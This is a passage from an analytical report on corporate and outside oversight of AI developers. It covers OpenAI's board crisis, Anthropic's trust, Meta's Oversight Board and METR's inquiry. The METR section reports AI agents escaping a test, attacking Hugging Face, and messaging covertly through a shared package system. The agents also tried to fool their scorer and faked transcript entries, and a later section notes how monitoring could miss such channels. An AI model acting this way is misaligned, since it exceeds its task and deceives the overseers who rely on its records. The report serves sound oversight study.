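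| Meta's Oversight Board | At first Meta and the co-chairs it picked, later the board itself | Order Meta to remove or restore a post | Donald Trump's suspension, 2021 |
| Google's external AI council | Google | Give advice | A staff protest against one member, 2019 |
| Axon's ethics board | At first Axon | Give advice | A plan for armed drones in schools, 2022 |

### OpenAI's board and the removal of Sam Altman

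OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It promised that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work) would benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company, with a cap on investors' returns, to raise money to train its models. The non-profit's board kept control. Its directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval.

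OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), a Chinese magazine article that retells a book by the journalist Karen Hao, describes how Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, told him he was fired. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him then left.

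In its announcement, the board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, gave examples in 2024. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She also said Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said the board didn't get the information it needed to do its job.

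Evidence from other insiders supports parts of this account. Sutskever had collected seventy pages of internal messages about Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Sutskever sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarises a New Yorker investigation in *OpenAI #16*. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports sworn testimony by Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered no.

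In an open letter, OpenAI staff accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee the company. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust had broken down and that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. It also found that the old board had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI didn't publish the full review.

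Both accounts describe a board that no longer trusted Altman, its chief executive. They differ on whether that was reason enough to dismiss him and whether the directors handled the dismissal competently. A slower process might have won the directors some support, but it would also have given Altman time to organise against them.

### Who had the leverage

Nobody overruled the board in law. The directors reversed their own decision because other people could make it too costly to keep.

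The staff had the most leverage. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. These figures come from *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report relaying Bloomberg's interview with Murati. If they had all resigned, the board would have been left with less than a tenth of the company's staff.

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, so it couldn't vote against Altman's removal. It could, however, offer jobs to Altman and anyone who came with him, which made the employees' threat to resign believable. Employees stood to lose much less by resigning with 700 colleagues and a job waiting than by resigning alone. Other investors, who also had no vote, were preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That gave many employees a financial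 reason to want the company intact with Altman in charge. We can't tell how many signed for the money, how many out of loyalty and how many because their colleagues were signing.

Murati's role shows that the people who give an overseer evidence may not support its decision. She had told the board about problems with Altman's management, and it made her interim chief executive. She then worked to bring him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. She was the first to sign the staff letter, and Sutskever signed it too. Murati said in 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly. Toner said in a deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it.

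The directors considered their information solid, but much of it came from executives who still worked for Altman, so they may have felt unable to publish it. The employees, whose cooperation the board needed, therefore had to judge the dismissal on one vague sentence without supporting evidence. Publishing more might not have changed the outcome, since the employees' financial interest would have been the same.

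Overseers can also suffer personally for their decisions. Toner was a 31-year-old academic little known outside the field, and Robison (2023) describes how quickly her role in the removal damaged her reputation online. Board members elsewhere who saw this might hesitate to vote against a popular chief executive.

### The 2025 restructuring and the Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the plan, because they supervise charities in the two states where OpenAI is incorporated and based. They let it go ahead after OpenAI gave several undertakings:

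- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays part of the Foundation. It can demand safeguards and even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own standards.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may observe the company's board meetings and see its information.
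- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about important changes to its governance.

The undertakings fixed one weakness of the old structure by letting public officials object if OpenAI weakens its overseer. But when the restructuring took effect, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors was therefore held mostly by those directors themselves.

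The committee's power to halt a release is much narrower than the power to dismiss a chief executive, which may make it easier to use. Employees are less likely to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of their leader.

### Who decided on the pause and the shelved release of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Altman announced that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public.

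The public record suggests that management, rather than the committee, made both decisions. Altman announced the August pause in his own post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the shelved release in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. According to Jain, the model hadn't quite met the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done. Neither news report mentions the committee. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". He credits OpenAI for it but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

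None of this proves that the committee was idle. It may have insisted on the decisions in private, or management may have acted because it expected the committee to object, in which case the veto had an effect without being used. Suppose a release is worth 10 to management, while a halt by the committee would cost it 20 in embarrassment and delay. Management will then ask for approval only if it thinks the chance of a halt is below one in three. If it expects the committee to halt half of all risky releases, it will never submit one, and the committee will have no halts on record, just as it would if it approved everything.

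Management also had other reasons to be careful, since the attack on Hugging Face had attracted bad publicity and a second one could have brought lawsuits or new laws. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know when the committee first saw the test results and what it advised. In an interview with the Associated Press in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

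The committee depends partly on staff who answer to management for its information. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Jain. Even if OpenAI is right, a part-time committee must rely heavily on what these people choose to tell it.

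Staff who are unhappy with management could warn the committee directly, but they may fear the consequences. In October 2026, three former employees alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to fire them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the dispute alone could discourage other employees from reporting concerns.

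Staff well below the committee now hold some of the power to stop work. Help Net Security describes a monitoring system that inspects models' activity during training and testing. When it flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity without waiting for a committee meeting. Whether staff follow this rule when an important run is at stake will be better evidence of their authority than the rule itself.

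### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a competing AI developer, in 2021, and Amodei became its chief executive. The founders had seen firsthand how OpenAI was structured. According to Hao's book, some members of Amodei's team at OpenAI believed that a 2019 deal gave Microsoft broader access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them.

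Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, and its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the founders didn't consider this enough. The legal form lets directors weigh the public's interests against profits, but it leaves them answerable only to shareholders. So Anthropic created a trust to choose some of the directors. It has places for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company and to be experts in fields such as AI safety and national security.

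The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which carries votes for directors but no right to profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trustees also gained the right to advance notice of certain important board actions. This gives them some information, but notice of a decision doesn't include the test results behind it.

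By October 2026, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), lists Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan in three of those seats and the fourth as vacant. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela, the company's president, and one director elected by investors. With six directors in office, the board could split three to three, and Dario Amodei could then decide the outcome because the chief executive has the casting vote. Once the trust filled the vacancy, its appointees could outvote him.

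Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, sets out the new terms. The trust will continue to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary investors therefore can't outvote the founders or the trust. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that each founder who stays has one vote on how to cast the founders' votes, so Amodei doesn't control them alone.

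The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade its elected directors to do so, or replace them with others who would. A board majority would then have to vote to remove a founder whom many employees admire, as at OpenAI in 2023. The share structure would not stop employees from threatening to leave.

Management also keeps some influence over who joins the board. US stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but a company that someone else controls can claim an exemption. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust can still vote for whomever it likes, but if it leaves the search for candidates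 to that committee, the executives may shape its choice, which is how boards lose independence in Hermalin and Weisbach's theory.

### The override and the unpublished agreement

The trust's independence depends on how easily others can change or abolish it. Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the trust for the Harvard forum call this a failsafe against the trustees' actions and add that some long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critic's post, objects that outsiders cannot judge these provisions without knowing the size of the supermajority or who counts toward it.

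According to loops, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contains no clause that lets shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's shares into ordinary ones requires the trust's consent. The override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. After the stock market filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the trust. The employees are due to receive their own class of shares, with votes on only a few matters.

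If he is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023. This could make a conflict more orderly. It also means the trust could lose to the people whose work it is meant to check.

The missing number determines how hard an override would be to pass. Suppose the founders' 50.1% of the votes counted toward one. If an override took two-thirds of all votes, the founders would also need a third of the other shareholders' votes, which popular founders could get fairly easily. If it took 85%, they would need 70% of those votes, which would be hard.

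Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, make similar criticisms in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026). They call the trust innovative but object that it works in "near-total opacity", that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that few people understand the shareholders' powers to override it. They have an interest in promoting their own board as a model, but their point about secrecy is strong, since Anthropic could publish the agreement without revealing anything about its technology. The short terms seem less serious. The trustees elect their successors, so a trustee who wants another year has to please the other trustees rather than the company.

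An override can also be reasonable, because five people who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue their own aims, and someone should be able to correct them. But it matters whether the people who can do so are the ones the trust oversees.

The trust's known decisions are its appointments, and no open conflict with management has tested it. Mowshowitz judges from these choices that the trust serves good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Among its appointees, Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell worked in the first Trump White House. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. People with these backgrounds may know how to question a chief executive, but they will depend on others to judge a model's test results.

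### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is older and has a much larger public record. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced it after several scandals over harmful posts, and the board took its first cases in 2020. It rules on whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. Users can appeal to the board, and Meta can also refer cases to it.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and can't take the money back. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta chose the first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other original members, but the board now has the main say over new ones. Members serve fixed terms, and Meta can't remove them over a ruling it dislikes. This removes the most obvious way to punish an overseer, though Meta still decides whether to add money when the current funds run out.

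The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless obeying them would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which Meta must answer in public but may reject. Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

A 2023 case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Oversight Board's binding rulings and its recommendations. The board ordered Meta to take down a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta complied. But Meta refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months, which would have cut him off from his audience on the platform.

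The best-known test of the Oversight Board's authority was Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board found that Facebook had been right to suspend him but that its rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and it gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose two years and later let him back. The board had made Facebook justify itself and set a time limit, but it left the most important part of the decision, the choice of penalty, to the company.

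During that case Facebook declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions and only partly answered two more. Later in 2021, after journalists revealed the scale of a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal, the board complained that the company hadn't been fully forthcoming about it. A body that can issue binding rulings may therefore still depend on journalists to find out which rules the company applies.

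The 75% adoption rate may include recommendations that Meta adopted only in part. Out of 300 recommendations, the rate would mean that Meta adopted 225 and rejected or ignored 75. If, hypothetically, Meta adopted half of the 225 only in part, it fully adopted fewer than four in ten of the 300. The published total is compatible with that split. Meta can also reply that a recommendation describes something it already does, and counting such replies as successes would overstate the board's influence. Outside reviewers could produce a more useful count by rating how burdensome each recommendation would have been for Meta and checking what changed afterwards.

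The rate also depends on what the board chooses to recommend. A board that wants to look effective can ask for changes Meta was going to make anyway, while one that asks for expensive changes will have a worse record even if it achieves more.

Meta may change its most important policies before its Oversight Board can review them. In January 2025, the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, when the changes were already in force, the board criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and outside its normal procedure. The volume of cases also limits the board. By the end of 2021, it had received more than a million appeals and published about 20 decisions. It can influence the other cases only if Meta applies the board's reasoning to them.

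### Two advisory panels that broke up

In March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. Google chose the members, and the council had no power to decide anything. It was supposed to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

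We therefore can't learn from Google's council whether the company would have followed its advice. The case does show that a panel is fragile if the company can abolish it with a blog post. Staff had the leverage here too, but they used it to oppose the council's membership rather than to support their chief executive.

In 2019 the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by publicly announcing a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

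The board's formal powers were the same in 2019 and 2022, so they can't explain why Axon followed its advice the first time and ignored it the second. Congruence is a more likely explanation, since advice seems to work best when the company doesn't strongly disagree with it. Axon may not have wanted face recognition very much in 2019, but Smith clearly wanted the drones in 2022.

Resigning was the strongest sanction Axon's advisers had. It drew attention to a decision the company would rather have defended on its merits. But members can resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with fewer internal critics. Public criticism of the plan was also intense, so Axon might have paused it even without the resignations.

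### What a few self-selected cases can show

Six bodies are too few to estimate how often company overseers fail. If we count OpenAI's old board, Google's council and Axon's board as failures, three of the six failed. Even if the six were a random sample of all such bodies, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 12% and 88%.

These case reports aren't a random sample. Companies choose whether to create an overseer, and those that do may care more about safety or face more public pressure. Companies also choose what the overseer controls, and they have good reason to keep the decisions that matter most to them. Quiet successes and quiet rubber-stamping both go unreported.

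One case can still disprove a general claim. The reversal at OpenAI shows that the right to dismiss the chief executive doesn't guarantee control, and Axon's decision about face recognition shows that a company sometimes follows advice it is free to ignore.

Comparisons within a single body are more informative than comparisons between companies, because the members, the company and the funding stay largely the same. Meta has to comply with the Oversight Board's rulings on posts, but it can reject the board's recommendations and has rejected about a quarter of them. This suggests that making a decision binding matters. However, Meta agreed to binding rulings only on individual posts, which are usually easy to remove or restore. If the rulings had covered its whole approach to moderation, Meta might have tried harder to avoid complying.

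In the clashes at OpenAI, Google and Axon, as in the school committees, the outcome also depended on people who had no formal part in the decision, such as employees, a business partner or the public. That pattern could partly reflect what journalists notice, since they rarely hear about a dispute until outsiders join it. A trust or committee that settled a serious disagreement in private would be the most useful case to study, but such cases are the least likely to become known.

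## Case reports of outside evaluators and auditors of AI developers

Boards and committees learn about a company's AI mostly from its staff, whereas outside evaluators can examine the AI directly. An evaluator may try to get a model to do something dangerous, try to bypass a safeguard, or investigate what went wrong in an incident. An auditor has the narrower job of checking whether the company did what a written standard or its own policy requires.

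Unless a law gives it rights, an evaluator depends on the developer for access to models, records and staff, and for enough time to study them. It also depends on the developer for money, or at least computing power, because testing a large model is expensive, and for permission to publish, because much of what it sees is confidential. Evaluators can rarely punish a developer, so they can influence its behavior only by persuading it or by informing someone who has power over it.

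### METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked for an independent audit from METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

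The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Many of the agents couldn't do this because the weakness they were given didn't provide a way in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents shared a system for installing software packages and found that they could leave each other messages in it.

METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They also developed ways to fake entries in their transcripts, the records of what each agent did and how it reasoned. They did this because they believed the scorer would read the transcripts, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

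At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained fake entries, though all those METR noticed were small trials. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found only a handful that had briefly considered doing so.

### How METR's access grew

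The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then invited them back twice, each time after they pointed out gaps in the data.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but not of how well they coordinated |
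| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% | Most of the published findings, including the successful faking of transcripts |

METR estimated these shares by picking messages at random from its copy of the agents' message board and checking whether it had the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. In the first sample, 15 messages concerned the attack, and METR could match only three of them to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and arrived at the 30% in the table. For the last visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and METR could then match 99 of 100 messages to a transcript.

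Other evaluators could use this method when a developer chooses which records to show them. It doesn't detect events that the developer has removed from both sets of records, and OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message board. METR saw no sign that OpenAI had removed events in this way.

The agreement with OpenAI also gave METR a little leverage because it let METR publicly describe the inquiry's scope and terms. In early August, METR asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if the report said what was missing. OpenAI at first chose that option because collecting the data would take time. After METR's next draft stated that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI provided a much more complete set. OpenAI may simply have wanted a better account of the attack, but a developer also has a reason to fill gaps in the data when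 it knows an evaluator will disclose them.

### What METR couldn't check

OpenAI set the inquiry's dates, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's systems that continued after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

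The inquiry's questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes would help or how training had produced the behaviour. These issues matter most for preventing another attack. The Decoder reported that, shortly before the inquiry, METR had said a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months. In six days, the inquiry established much of what the agents did, but readers still have to rely mainly on OpenAI to judge whether it could happen again.

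METR could not run its own experiments on the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated this model after the attack and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the attacking agents had also run on. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that METR sometimes didn't notice for a while. For example, one attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the agent analysing the incident did not make clear that this was deceptive.

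METR couldn't rule out that its AI assistants had lied, although it found no specific instance. Kolt raises this worry about using AI to monitor AI. Using another developer's model might have reduced the risk, but OpenAI would have had to show its confidential records to a competitor's system. Some findings, such as message counts, depend less on the assistants' judgement than others, such as interpretations of why an agent joined the attack.

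### Money, redactions and goodwill

METR says it took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The investigators couldn't keep any of this as income, so it gave them only a weak motive to write a favourable report. But because OpenAI provided the access, it controlled how much analysis they could do. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised their limit on text processed per minute tenfold.

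OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, although METR's private version contained more than a hundred, and it removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and METR wrote that it had not. This disclosure is much better than silent editing, though readers must still trust METR's judgment of what is important.

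METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. The investigators say these concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

METR had no fee to lose, but by the honesty condition from collusion theory, the risk of losing access can also discourage a frank report. Even an evaluator that cares only about the public might soften a report to keep its access. Suppose, for illustration, that a frank report is worth 10 to the public and a softened one 8, but a frank report cuts the chance of being invited to a second, final investigation from 90% to 60%. The evaluator would report frankly on the second investigation, which would again be worth 10. Softening the first report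 then gives the public 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17 on average, and a frank first report gives it 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16.

If the evaluator had a right to enter regardless of what it wrote, a blunt report would be worth 20 and a softened one 18. An enforceable right of access can therefore make a report more honest as well as improve the evidence behind it. Nothing in METR's report suggests that METR hid a serious finding, and METR itself disclosed the pressure, which a captured evaluator would have had little reason to do.

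### The pledges to embed evaluators

An evaluator that works inside a company all the time could notice problems earlier than one that arrives after an incident and has to reconstruct what happened. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators such as METR assess the company's models and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

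Anthropic was the first to announce an agreement. In October it said that METR's staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except for categories it considers especially risky to leak, including the architecture, or internal design, of its models.

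This exception is understandable, because a leaked design could be very valuable to a competitor. But design also affects how easily people can oversee a model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. Some researchers worry that models with new designs will do more of their reasoning in a form nobody can read. An evaluator that can't ask about the design may notice that a model has become harder to monitor but be unable to find out why, or whether the next model will be harder still.

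OpenAI moved more slowly. It ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. In a 9 October statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was still finalising contracts with them.

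As far as the public accounts show, both companies went beyond what the law required. Permanent access would solve METR's shortage of time, but it could worsen the problem of relying on a company's goodwill. An evaluator based in the company's offices has more to lose from a quarrel than one that visits for six days, and its staff may come to see the company's employees as colleagues.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

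Access also depends on company employees who are willing to explain what an outsider is looking at. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack.

Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI gave their contact with outsiders as the reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Forlini quotes him as adding, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. He called the stated grounds a pretext.

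Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by the three employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI says that all three repeatedly broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statements are less clear about the evaluators' role. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported on 1 October that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI. OpenAI later told NPR that the mishandling went beyond such work. These accounts suggest that contact with an evaluator was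 part, but not all, of OpenAI's case against at least one of the three.

A suspected leak seems to have started the investigation. In September, a news article described a new and less transparent design behind OpenAI's Astra model. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security team then asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected them of revealing model designs to an outside safety researcher. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* names him as Ryan Greenblatt. He was the Redwood researcher on METR's inquiry. The three deny being the article's source.

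Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, because people use them both to hide leaks and to protect private conversations. Sutskever used them in 2023 when he sent OpenAI's board evidence about Altman.

Both sides' accounts could be partly true. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak could have believed he was doing his job while a security officer applying stricter rules believed he was not. OpenAI could settle some of the doubt by showing an independent person which information it thinks the three mishandled and which rule applied at the time, but it says it prefers to keep individual employment matters private.

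Whoever is right, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had put the data together. An evaluator can request only records it knows exist, and employees who fear for their jobs have less reason to mention others. A contract guaranteeing access to computers doesn't solve this. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside organisations, which would help honest employees and make real violations easier to prove. According to NPR, an OpenAI research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

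The three addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others. The letter is a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. The committee's response, if it is ever made public, would be useful evidence of how much real authority the committee has.

### The White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges separately. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The accord commits the companies to four layers of control, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

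On 3 December, administration officials met the companies to agree on dates. The table combines the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), with the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What it should do | Date agreed in December |
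|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
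| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because by February anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and whom. However, the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so it may start work without knowing the minimum acceptable level of control. Starting early could be an advantage if the auditor helps write the standards, but it would later be judging its own work.

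A deeper weakness is that the auditor has to assess whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer sets its monitoring to flag any agent that connects to the open internet, and it flags every one, the auditor can truthfully report that the controls work as intended. But the monitoring would miss agents that pass messages through a shared system for installing software, as OpenAI's agents did in July. An auditor might never look for this problem unless it is free to ask whether the controls are adequate, not just whether they work as intended.

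The White House statement says that the companies will hire the auditors, which implies that each company chooses and pays its own auditor and presumably can replace it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so the public may learn of a bad result only if the company publishes it.

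This is close to the arrangement in Gujarat before the reform, when auditors chosen and paid by the factories mostly failed to report illegal pollution. AI auditors may do better because there are fewer of them, journalists follow their work closely, and some, like METR, don't accept payment for independent assessments. But the accord doesn't require these safeguards, so a company could satisfy it by hiring a more accommodating auditor.

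The independent committee is supposed to prevent this. It could do so if it selected the auditor, could protect the auditor from dismissal by management, and had members who wanted to hear bad news. At a company whose directors mostly owe their seats to the chief executive, an unwelcome report could go no further than the committee.

The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law could make the audit compulsory, which would guarantee work for auditors and prevent a developer from dropping the audit when a release was urgent. But if the law left the rest of the accord unchanged, the auditor would be no more independent, because the developer would still choose it, pay it and receive its report.

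## Public authorities with legal powers over AI and how they use them

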